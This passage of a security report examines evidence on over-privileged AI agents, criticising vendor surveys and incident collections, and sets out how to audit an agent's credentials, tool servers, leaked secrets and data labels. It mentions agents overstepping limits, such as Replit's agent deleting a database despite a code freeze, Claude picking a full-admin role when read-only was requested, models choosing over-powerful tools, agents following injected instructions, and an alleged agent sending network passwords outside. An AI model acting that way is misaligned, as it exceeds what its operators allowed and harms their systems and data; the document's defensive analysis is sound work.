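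AI models first classified the failures by layer. When Telukunta and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models from different companies, the models' agreement on each failure's main layer was 0.643 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The 82% depends on the additional layers, where the models agreed much less. The average overlap between their lists of additional layers was 0.173, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no layers in common. The first author then settled the disagreements. The published margin of error, 71% to 90%, accounts for chance in the selection of cases but not for the models' disagreement about how to classify them.

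The layers also do little to settle the dispute over privileges. Telukunta and colleagues assigned 52 of the 62 failures (84%) mainly to the individual agent, but their controls for that layer include least-privilege access to tools as well as limits on the agent's planning and behaviour, so the count doesn't separate faults in the model from excessive privileges. They also assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, and they point out that this pushes cases toward the individual agent.

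| Collection | Cases | Includes demonstrations | Who assigned the labels | Why it cannot separate access from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Yes | One curator, then a reviewer who saw the labels | Tool access unknown in every record |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | No | Two researchers, who both coded a fifth of the cases | "Boundary violation" covers both |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Yes, if against live products | AI models, with the first author settling disagreements | The individual-agent layer covers both |

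The three collections also overlap because all drew on the AI Incident Database, which supplied 35 of the 62 cases in the smallest one. Their shared finding that failures have several causes is therefore based partly on the same incidents, often using the same news reports.

### Teleport's 76% and 17%

The main figure behind the claim about privileges comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). In December 2025, a market research firm telephoned 205 security and infrastructure leaders at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Among companies with over-privileged AI systems, 76% reported an AI-related incident, about 4.5 times the 17% among companies whose systems had only the access their tasks required.

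That ratio compares the shares of companies with at least one incident, so a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty. Teleport also presents it as "4.5x fewer incidents", which is a different claim, and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) repeated that claim in similar terms.

It is also unclear that "over-privileged" meant more access than the task needs. Teleport describes the two groups that way, but the question it reports asked whether AI systems had more access than a human would get for the same task, and 70% of respondents said yes. Teleport doesn't publish the sizes of the groups. If they follow this 70/30 split, the overall incident rate should be

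0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% = 58%

The survey's actual overall rate was 59%, so this was probably the dividing line. It is questionable because an agent that watches a thousand servers may need more access than any one employee has, and an agent with the same access as an engineer can still have far more than its task needs, as Amazon's Kiro apparently did.

The 59% also includes companies that only suspected an incident, which make up about four in ten of that group. Only 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident, and the other 24% thought they had had one but could not prove it. Proof may be hard to get, since 68% of organisations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

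Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups. On the 70/30 split, the 17% represents roughly 10 of 61 companies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 28%, far below 76%. However, the survey can't show that access caused the gap.

### Other ways to get the same gap

The respondents judged both the access and the incidents, and one answer may have influenced the other. A company that has had an incident usually investigates and may discover that its agent had too many permissions, while a company that hasn't may assume its permissions are about right without checking. So over-privilege may cause incidents, but incidents may also make companies more likely to report over-privilege.

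A company careful enough to limit its agents' permissions probably also keeps test databases separate, reviews risky changes and makes backups. The benefit attributed to limited permissions in the survey therefore includes whatever the other precautions achieved.

A company's chance of at least one incident also grows with the number of agents it runs, which Teleport does not report. Suppose a least-privilege company runs 6 independent agents, each with a 3% risk of causing an incident in a year. Its chance of at least one incident that year is then about 17%, the rate in the survey. The table shows the risk per agent that would produce the 76% rate for over-privileged companies, for different numbers of agents.

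| Agents at the over-privileged company | Risk per agent needed to reach 76% | Compared with the 3% at the other company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 7 times |
| 18 | 7.6% | 2.5 times |
| 47 | 3% | The same |

Excess access could be more dangerous than it appears from the survey's headline result, or it could make no difference. The number of agents could explain the whole gap only if the over-privileged companies had nearly eight times as many as the others. That is a large difference, but the surveyed companies varied at least twentyfold in their number of employees. A smaller difference in the number of agents could also explain the gap if the other companies took better precautions.

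Teleport itself uses this kind of explanation for other findings. Financial companies had the highest incident rate, at 84%, and Teleport suggests that they are probably further along in adopting AI rather than inherently less secure. Companies that felt confident about their AI deployment had a rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Teleport concludes that confidence doesn't predict safety, but doesn't recommend lowering confidence to prevent incidents. It doesn't apply the same caution to access, where it calls least privilege the "highest-ROI intervention".

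Teleport sells access controls, and its marketing goes further than the report by describing the link between access and incidents as causal. Its press release said that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher incident rate (Teleport, 2026), and on the company's blog, Pitts (2026) wrote in *2026 Research* that least-privileged access "decreases" incident rates by 4.5 times. The report also calls access the most predictive factor, but each of its published comparisons covers only one factor. Analyzing confidence, industry, size and access together might produce a different ranking.

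Narrower access should still prevent some incidents, whatever the survey found, because an agent cannot use a permission it doesn't have. But the survey is weak evidence for any particular estimate of how many incidents it would prevent.

### What 1Password's respondents reported

1Password, which sells password and credential management, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American companies with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half in software development. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents said their company had experienced a security incident or breach from over-privileged non-human identities. Among developers who use AI agents, the figure was 33%.

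A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses, such as a service account or an API key. Companies had many of them long before LLM agents existed. A respondent whose company was breached through an old backup script with too many permissions could truthfully choose this answer, so the 33% does not measure how many incidents agents caused.

The question was also leading, because it covered only incidents that came from over-privilege and had no matching option for incidents that came from an agent's bad decision. Respondents had to decide the cause themselves. Without a comparison group of least-privilege companies, the result can show that many people blame excess permissions, but not whether they are right.

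The survey's evidence about behaviour has similar limits. About 47% of developers agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content, such as a webpage or an email. Atwell describes this as prompt injection, but developers could agree even if there was no attacker or harm, for example if an agent had followed an outdated set-up step in a project's documentation. The 47% also can't be compared directly with the 33%, because it covers developers' own agents, while the 33% covers their whole company.

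The most common problem with non-human identities, reported by 38% of respondents, was disruption or delay from credential issues such as expired or revoked credentials. Short-lived credentials give an agent less time to misuse them, but they can also expire before it finishes its work. An estimate of the benefits of least privilege should account for these disruptions and delays.

Atwell also reports that agents reached unapproved data at 41% of organisations, which comes closer to measuring excess access directly. But she concedes that nobody can do more than make a best guess about which systems agents are using. A third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many non-human identities or agents their company had.

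### IBM and the missing base rate

For IBM's annual report on data breaches, the Ponemon Institute interviewed staff at more than 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related incident lacked controls such as role-based access and multifactor authentication on their AI systems.

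Of the organisations that had an AI incident, 92% lacked access controls, but that figure means little until we know how many organisations without an AI incident also lacked them. If that share were also 92%, there would be no association between missing controls and incidents. Help Net Security reports that two in five organisations apply access controls to their AI models and data, which gives a rough base rate of 60% without them.

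| | With access controls | Without access controls |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 400 | 600 |
| Had an AI incident | 16 | 184 |
| Incident rate | 4% | 31% |

On these numbers, organisations without controls had nearly eight times the incident rate of those with them, a wider gap than Teleport's. But the calculation assumes that both figures come from the same question, and they may not, since one is worded to cover controls on AI models and applications and the other controls on models and data. The explanations for Teleport's gap also apply here, because an organisation that protects its AI systems probably protects other things, and nobody counted the systems in use.

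These controls also differ from least privilege for agents. Multifactor authentication on an AI application limits who can get into it, but not what an agent can do with its own credentials once a legitimate user sets it to work. Replit's user was properly logged in when the agent deleted the database. IBM's figures are therefore more relevant to outsiders breaking into AI systems than to over-privileged agents.

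*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that the problem "rarely starts with the model itself". The published causes don't establish this. IBM attributes 27% of the AI breaches to compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and 27% to cloud misconfiguration. Even if no breach had both causes, 46% had neither, and some of those may well have started with the model.

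A comparison with the previous year doesn't help much either. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had AI breaches and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The share of organisations with AI breaches has since grown, while the share of breached organisations without those controls has fallen slightly. Wider use of AI could explain the growth without any change in the risk per system. IBM also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advertises its products for managing agents' identities beside the findings on the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026).

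### The data that would settle the question

A useful study would start with a list of the agents each company runs, including those that never cause trouble, and the number of tasks they perform. For each agent, it would record the model and version, the permissions it holds and those its tasks have required. When something goes wrong, the company would save the permissions in force at that moment, because administrators often change them within hours. Someone who doesn't know what the agent was allowed to do should decide whether the event counts as an incident.

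Because incidents are rare, investigators can avoid collecting all this for every agent by using a case-control study, the method epidemiologists use for rare diseases. For each incident, they pick a few agents that did similar work at the same company on the same day without failing, and compare their permissions with those of the agent that failed. If 30 of 40 agents with incidents were over-privileged, compared with 80 of 160 similar agents without incidents, the odds of over-privilege would be 3 to 1 and 1 to 1. The odds of an incident would then be about three times as high for over-privileged agents. Choosing agents from the same company removes most of the effect of some companies being more careful than others.

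A company could get even stronger evidence from an experiment. For a year, it would limit a randomly chosen half of its agents to the permissions their tasks require, leave the rest unchanged, and log both refused and successful calls. If both groups attempted harmful actions equally often but the restricted group did less harm, the difference would be due to access. The company could also use the log to measure how often the restricted agents worked around the new limits and how much legitimate work those limits blocked.

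Few companies could run this trial alone. Suppose 3% of agents cause an incident in a year and narrower permissions halve that rate. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 1,500 agents in each group. Several companies would probably have to pool their results, using the same definitions of "incident" and "over-privileged". They would also have to repeat the trial as models change, because narrower permissions would prevent fewer incidents if models attempted fewer harmful actions.

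## Checking which credentials an agent holds and what they allow

Before release, whoever is responsible for an agent can find out what it is able to do and reduce that, although no trial has measured how much harm narrower permissions prevent across many companies. The reviewer finds every identity the agent can use, works out what each one allows, compares that with what the tasks need, removes or narrows the excess, and attempts the forbidden actions in a safe copy of the system. The order matters because a comparison that leaves out one forgotten key makes the agent look safer than it is.

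### Finding every identity

According to Microsoft (2026), teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, under rights a user has delegated, or under a mix of the two. A coding agent may have its own service account and also run inside a developer's login session, where it can use the developer's cloud profile and any website the developer is logged in to. Configuration files and environment variables may contain keys, and each tool may hold a credential that the agent can use but never sees. For each credential, the reviewer should record who owns it, where it is stored, when it expires and which services accept it.

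Credentials inside tools are easy to miss. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools to the agent, such as a mailbox search, and sends the request to the mail service itself. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and a server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment. In practice, this often means a key in a settings file.

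OAuth is a standard that lets users grant access to their data without handing over a password or a permanent key. The user logs in at the service that holds the data and approves a stated set of permissions, called scopes. The service then issues a token that carries only those permissions and usually expires. But some services don't support OAuth, and Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how their users must give the MCP server a long-lived API key instead.

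*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined 5,205 open-source code repositories, using a language model to read each one's README file. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables.

The 53% figure is more reliable than the 88% figure, which includes the 26.4% of servers where the model detected a mention of credentials but could not identify their type. Skverer says the model probably answered the yes-or-no question inaccurately. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages may describe roughly 3,600 servers. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells a product that replaces static keys.

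Counts of servers running on the internet give different results. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 servers. Of these, 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth on only 34 of 414 audited servers (8%). Both studies examined the credentials a server requires from whoever connects to it, while Skverer examined the credentials it uses to reach the service behind it. A reviewer has to check both, since a server with a carefully limited token may still let strangers use its tools.

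Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. The team also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it could test.

### Secrets that tools print

Some credentials end up where nobody meant to put them. An agent skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a task, such as fetching web pages. It usually runs with all the access of the program that launched it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, then ran each of the 3,156 matching skills in an isolated container with fake credentials. Each fake credential carried a unique marker, so the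 team could trace a leak to the skill that caused it.

Three reviewers examined the suspicious cases and confirmed 1,708 issues in 520 skills (3.1%). The team classed 437 of these skills as negligent and 83 as malicious. Debug logging, in which a script prints its internal values to help the developer find mistakes, accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the negligent skills (73.5%) and 59% of issues overall.

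Printing a token is riskier when an agent runs the script than when only a developer sees the output, because the agent's harness returns the output to the model as the result of the tool call, just as it returned the failing tests in the bug-fixing job. The token then normally goes to the model's provider with the following steps, and it stays in the transcript. Someone who can question the agent, or place text where the agent will read it, may get the agent to repeat the token.

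The 3.1% is probably an undercount for this marketplace, because the search skipped skills without a recognised keyword and traced code only in Python and JavaScript. Rates in other marketplaces may differ. The figure also combines more and less serious leaks. In 237 of the negligent skills, the credential leaked when the researchers supplied hostile text but in at most one of three ordinary runs.

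A reviewer's list of stored keys is incomplete until someone has also searched old transcripts and logs. Saved approvals belong on the list too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run.

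### Working out what each credential allows

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as a set of operation–resource pairs, such as "delete" and "customer database". The set includes every operation the agent can cause on a resource, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

To work out what an agent can do, the reviewer starts with the permissions attached to each credential, adds those that come through groups and roles, and subtracts whatever an explicit rule forbids. The reviewer then checks whether any remaining permission gives access to another credential. If one does, the reviewer includes that credential and repeats the calculation until a round adds nothing new. For example, an agent that can read a folder containing a database password can also do whatever that password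 allows.

The access an agent inherits can be hard to see in an administrator's console. Compass Security explains that in Microsoft's identity system, Entra, a parent object called a blueprint holds the login credentials for a family of agents, so compromising the blueprint may affect all of them. Agents in Entra can also receive permissions through group memberships. According to Microsoft, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity unless the company has set a blocking policy.

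Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools. A classic access token with the usual repository scope gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is as many as 2,000 pairs of tool and repository, of which the task needs two. The leak in the GitHub MCP demonstration depended on this unneeded access.

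The reviewer should also look at what the permissions allow together. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository can combine information from all four.

A limit belongs in this calculation only if something outside the agent enforces it. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count, as Replit's code freeze showed, and neither does a setting that the agent can change or a project file can override.

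Even a careful calculation of an agent's authority gives only a minimum. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a company can count only the authority it knows it has issued, which leaves out tokens that tool servers have kept and credentials embedded in tools.

### Comparing access with need

Suppose an online shop's customer service agent has 40 permissions and has used only 6 of them over 90 days, leaving 34 (85%) unused. That percentage doesn't show which permissions to remove, so the reviewer sorts through them with the people responsible for the agent's tasks.

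| Permissions | Number | What the reviewer learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 6 | Reading orders, deliveries, products and contact details; adding notes; issuing refunds | Keep, but limit each to the records the tasks involve |
| Unused, and no task needs them | 25 | Left over from a pilot, such as deleting accounts and changing staff roles | Remove at once |
| Unused, and nobody is sure | 4 | Changing delivery addresses in bulk, for example | Switch off, with a quick way to restore them |
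| Unused, but rare and necessary | 5 | Mass refunds after a product recall; the export for the annual tax return | Grant on request, with approval and an expiry time |

Deleting every permission that doesn't appear in the log would remove some that are needed for rare tasks. A task done one day a year has about a 75% chance of falling outside a randomly chosen 90-day window. The accounting calendar and emergency instructions are better places to find such tasks than a longer log.

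The agent now holds 6 permissions all the time and 5 for short periods. If it needs each of the 5 for one day in the next 90, it will hold 545 permission-days (6 × 90 + 5) instead of 3,600 (40 × 90), a reduction of about 85%.

Such counts treat every permission as equally dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the shop's 40 permissions consist of 24 to read, 12 to write and 4 to administer, the total weight is 96. Removing the 20 unused read permissions would halve the count but lower the weight only to 76, so the administrative permissions should be removed first. The weights are somewhat arbitrary, and they ignore confidentiality, so reading a product description and reading a medical record both count as 1.

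A permission the agent has used isn't necessarily one it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), eleven models chose between more and less powerful tools when a less powerful one was enough. Six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 65% for one small open model and under 10% for the best model, and it rose after a tool had failed. Newer models have since replaced those tested. *FORTIS* (2026) describes a similar habit under ordinary conditions. When asked to handle several items, models picked a tool that covers many resources, even though using a narrow one repeatedly would have worked.

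When an agent uses broader permissions than its tasks require, its log shows more access than it needs, and a reviewer who grants everything in the log will make the excess permanent. It is better to check whether a narrower permission could have replaced each one the agent used to complete the same task. Parkinson and colleagues add that regular use of a permission shows an operational need for it but doesn't show that it is safe for the agent to hold permanently.

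### Removing the excess and trying the forbidden actions

Removing a permission is simple when it belongs to the agent alone. If it comes from a group, removing it may affect other members, so the agent usually has to be taken out of the group and given the few permissions it needs directly. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and for making changes, with each role restricted by resource, operation and type of data. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

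A leaked credential needs replacing as well as deleting. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from their repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. Those credentials stay usable until the service that accepts them cancels them.

The reviewer then tests the new limits in a copy of the system that has the same roles and policies but invented records and separate credentials. A script should make the forbidden calls directly, using the agent's credentials for the copy and running where the agent runs there. Asking the model to make the calls would not reliably test the limits, because the model might refuse to delete an account even if its credentials allowed it to.

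The shop's agent should now fail whenever it tries to use any of the 34 withheld permissions. If it can reach the shop's systems by three routes (its own account, an employee's session and an MCP server), testing each permission by each route takes 102 attempts. After each attempt, the reviewer should check the records as well as the error message, since a service can report an error after it has made the change. The 5 rare permissions should work once someone approves them and stop working when the approval expires. The 6 ordinary ones should work throughout.

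A few further checks concern the credentials themselves:

- Use a token at a server it was not issued for. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to refuse such tokens and forbids them to pass a client's token along to another service.
- Cancel a token while the agent is working, and time how long it continues to work. Services may have stored a copy of the earlier approval.
- Place marked fake credentials in the environment, as Chen and colleagues did, run the agent's normal tasks, and search the transcripts for the markers.

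A refusal in the copy is evidence about the live system only if the two have the same policies. The reviewer should therefore export both sets of policies and compare them on the day of the test, and again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Choosing how the agent holds its credentials

A review removes an agent's current excess access, but the design of its credentials determines how quickly that excess returns. Ganesan drew four classes of failure from five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, and these classes are a useful guide to credential design.

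| Failure class | What it looks like | Design that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the machine can read the key, and anyone who copies it can use it elsewhere | Short-lived tokens, and a broker that keeps secrets away from the agent |
| In-agent controls | The safeguard runs inside the process it is meant to restrain | Enforcement by the broker or the receiving service |
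| Over-broad scope | The credential allows more than the task needs, for longer | Scope set for each task, and narrowed on delegation |
| Missing attribution | The service cannot tell the agent from the person it works for | An identity for the agent, linked to a named person |

**Own identity or the user's.** An agent that borrows the user's identity can never exceed that user's rights, and it needs no new account. But the logs then show only the user. With its own identity, an agent can have far fewer permissions than the user, and an administrator can disable it without locking anyone out. The danger is then the confused deputy, as when an employee obtains everyone's salary from an agent that has access to the personnel database. The safest rule is to allow only the overlap:

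allowed actions = what the agent may do ∩ what the requesting user may do

An OAuth extension allows a token to identify both the agent and the person it acts for. However, older services often don't support such tokens, and an agent that runs on a nightly schedule may have no requesting user.

**Static keys and short-lived tokens.** A static key works with almost every service and doesn't expire halfway through a job, but a thief who copies it can use it until it is replaced. In one of the incidents Ganesan lists, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With a one-hour token, which GitHub offers for named repositories and permissions, the average is 30 minutes, which is still long enough for a program to copy a database.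 Short-lived tokens often come with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new ones. One skill in Chen and colleagues' study printed both, which removed most of the benefit of the short expiry time.

**Broad or per-task scope.** A GitHub assistant that summarises issues may later need to repair code, which a fixed narrow scope would block. MCP's current rules let an agent start with a small scope and request more when a server refuses a call. But under those rules, the client should request the new scopes together with the ones it already has, so the agent gains permissions as it works, and the procedure has no step for removing them.

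Parkinson and colleagues propose making extra permissions leases that expire, and having the agent use up a visible budget while it holds them. In their simulation, an agent repairing a build reads the code first, requests write access once it knows the fix, and returns it after 6 minutes. If the agent had requested read and write access together at the start for 20 minutes, write access would have stayed open more than three times as long. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they say it is an open question whether real models would respond to such a budget.

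An agent's secrets may be visible to the model or held by a separate broker, a program that makes or signs requests itself. With a broker, the model can ask for an action but never sees the key, so it can't print it. One simple version is a free tool from Astrix that fetches keys from a vault when an MCP server starts. However, it puts the key into the server's environment variables, and Skverer concedes that it doesn't narrow the key's permissions or shorten its lifetime.

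Ganesan's own design, published in November 2026, goes much further. A separate authenticator would keep a different key for each service in secure hardware, and a person would sign a statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when. The harness, rather than the model, would supply the service's address, so an agent tricked into contacting an impostor would have no valid key for it. Nobody has fully built this system, and Ganesan reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. He predicts that it would have blocked or contained the five incidents, but this is his judgement from reading the incident reports. On ordinary computers, the system's check on which program is asking for a signature would be weak, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat it.

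Any broker adds another system to run, and agents stop working if it fails. It also can't screen out foolish requests that the rules allow.

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Ganesan requires the receiving agent's services, actions and expiry time to all fall within those of the agent that delegates. If the shop's agent asks a helper to summarise one delivery problem, the helper should get permission to read that delivery and nothing else. Michael Scott of Immuta told Help Net Security that without a record of these hand-offs, a security team may see only that a service account opened sensitive data, not who authorised it or why.

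When a delegating agent narrows a helper's credentials, it has to predict what the helper will need, and each wrong guess means another request. Narrowing also doesn't stop helpers from combining their access. If one helper can read private files, another can post to a public website, and the two can exchange messages, together they can publish the files. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that helpers share a history, so that once any of them has read private data alongside untrusted text, none can publish without an exception from the owner.

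### What narrow access costs and what it can't prevent

Developers rightly complain that tight limits break useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Before release, the shop can estimate how much useful work the new limits would break by running a sample of past requests under them and counting the legitimate ones that fail. If the agent handles 400 requests a day and 1% need a withheld permission, a supervisor gets 4 approval requests a day. If 10% do, the supervisor gets 40, and the limits are probably too tight.

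The number of approval requests matters because people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the normal ones. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

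The testers were working in a practice environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also reported the result while explaining why it had made the automated check the default. Even so, such a low result makes it hard to defend a design that relies mainly on a person approving requests all day. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests. This is a reason to ask for fewer approvals, each covering a meaningful step, such as a day's access for a product recall. The person approving should see facts from the system that issues the permission, because hostile text may have shaped the agent's explanation.

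Automated checks can also catch an agent requesting more access than its task requires. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The check detected the mismatch, though it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

The shop's agent must be able to issue refunds, so narrow permissions won't stop it from issuing wrong ones. A limit of $50 per refund helps, but 1,000 such refunds still cost $50,000. Adding a limit of 40 refunds a day would cap the loss at $2,000 a day. Surapani and colleagues name limiting the combined effect of individually permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Such a limit is easy to set for money but much harder for reading orders, because one order may reveal a customer's illness while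 a thousand others reveal nothing of interest, and the permission list shows only that the agent may read orders.

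## Checking what data an agent can reach and how it is labelled

The online shop can mark how sensitive its data is with machine-readable labels such as "public", "internal" or "confidential". A rule that relies on these labels does not cover a sensitive document that nobody has labelled, such as a redundancy plan.

Unmarked files used to have some protection because an employee might need hours to find one. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that agents weaken this protection because they search quickly and keep going after a few failed attempts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, shows users only what they already have permission to see, but that is often far more than anyone intended because of sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which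 sells monitoring for agents, told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no number.

### Missing, wrong and ignored labels

A file with no label needs someone who knows the data to supply one. A wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one because the rules appear to work. If an employee pastes salaries into a spreadsheet marked "public", the software will follow its rules and allow the spreadsheet to be shared. Software can also ignore a correct label, and relabelling files won't fix that.

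Companies can set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from using anything labelled confidential. In early 2026, Copilot Chat used correctly labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Office365ITPros could not tell whether the fault had always been there.

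The known harm was small. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", since the emails were the user's own (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). England's health service, which had posted a notice about the fault, said that no patient data had been exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". That may be true of the settings, but Copilot was not following them, so an administrator who checked only the settings and labels would have found nothing wrong.

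A rule can also miss a correctly labelled item because of where it is stored. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, the rule for files initially covered only files in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage. Microsoft later extended it to files stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop. In the 2025 preview, Microsoft warned that an excluded file could still appear in an answer's citations, where its title alone might reveal sensitive information.

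Some software looks for sensitive content directly. Microsoft offers a check on what users type into Copilot that works even if the data has no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control, estimated for release in January 2027, that would keep files and emails already identified as sensitive out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork. Automatic detection works best on data in a fixed format, such as card numbers. A person usually has to recognise less uniform material, such as a redundancy plan.

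### "Unclassified" in the Pentagon case

In this report, "unclassified" data is data that has no label. The US government uses the word for information that is not confidential, secret or top secret. It calls some of this information "controlled unclassified information" and limits who may see it and how they must handle it, so a document can be unclassified in the government's sense and still carry a label.

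The two meanings are easy to confuse in a case that WIRED reported on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* recounts that an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a Defense Department system used by several intelligence agencies. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and holds controlled unclassified information. The contractor's login reportedly gave the agent administrative access for two months. The agent appears to have sent the login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

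Accenture said that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the company did not identify the investigators or clarify whether it was denying that the connection and the transmission took place. The Defense Department declined to comment on its systems. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of login details as confirmed, but the other two accounts of WIRED's reporting don't support that, so the leak remains an allegation.

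Even if the allegations are true, the case is weak evidence about missing labels. Passwords are sensitive whatever their label, and none of these accounts mentions how anyone had labelled the network map. The failure they describe comes mainly from the agent's authority, since it had both an administrator's login and a route to the internet.

### Estimating how many sensitive files have no label

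The reviewer first lists every store the agent can read, including shared drives, mailboxes, databases, support tickets and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. The credentials found in the access review show where to look. It also helps to search under the agent's identity, because this returns what the agent would find, including folders that someone opened to the whole company years ago.

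Few companies can read every file, so the reviewer takes a random sample. Suppose the shop's agent can reach 20,000 unlabelled files and 800 marked confidential. The reviewer draws 200 of the unlabelled files and asks the data owners whether disclosing each one would harm a customer, an employee or the company. The owners judge 12 to be sensitive.

Estimated share = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 3.5% to 10.2%. The best estimate is 1,200 sensitive files without a label, but the number could plausibly be from about 700 to 2,000. If all 800 labelled files are sensitive, the shop has about 2,000 sensitive files, and a rule that acts on the label would miss 60% of them (the interval is 46% to 72%).

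A sample of 800 files with the same proportion of sensitive files would narrow the first interval to between 4.6% and 7.9%. Even if none of the 200 files had been sensitive, as many as 300 files in the store (1.5%) could be.

A single sample can easily miss a small store. If 100 of the 20,000 files are in a personnel folder, the sample has a 37% chance of including none of them, so the reviewer should sample such folders separately. The estimate also gives a file containing every customer's address the same weight as a single complaint letter. It depends on the owners' judgement, which the reviewer can check by having two people assess the same files independently.

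The sample also shows where to start labelling. If 9 of the 12 sensitive files came from two folders, the shop can mark everything in those folders confidential by default and let the owners remove the label where it isn't needed. To find wrong labels, the reviewer takes a similar sample of files marked "public".

### Tracing where data may go

Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who receives the data. The shop may tell a customer when her order will arrive but not what it pays the supplier. For each data store, the reviewer therefore asks the owner which destinations are acceptable, then lists every destination the agent can send that data to.

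Agents can send data to places that are easy to overlook, such as a shared calendar or the company that runs the model. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) had agents book a flight with a passport number and a payment card, then add the trip to a calendar that other people could see. The company that runs the model normally receives whatever the agent reads, which is how it received the passwords in NordLayer's configuration-file case.

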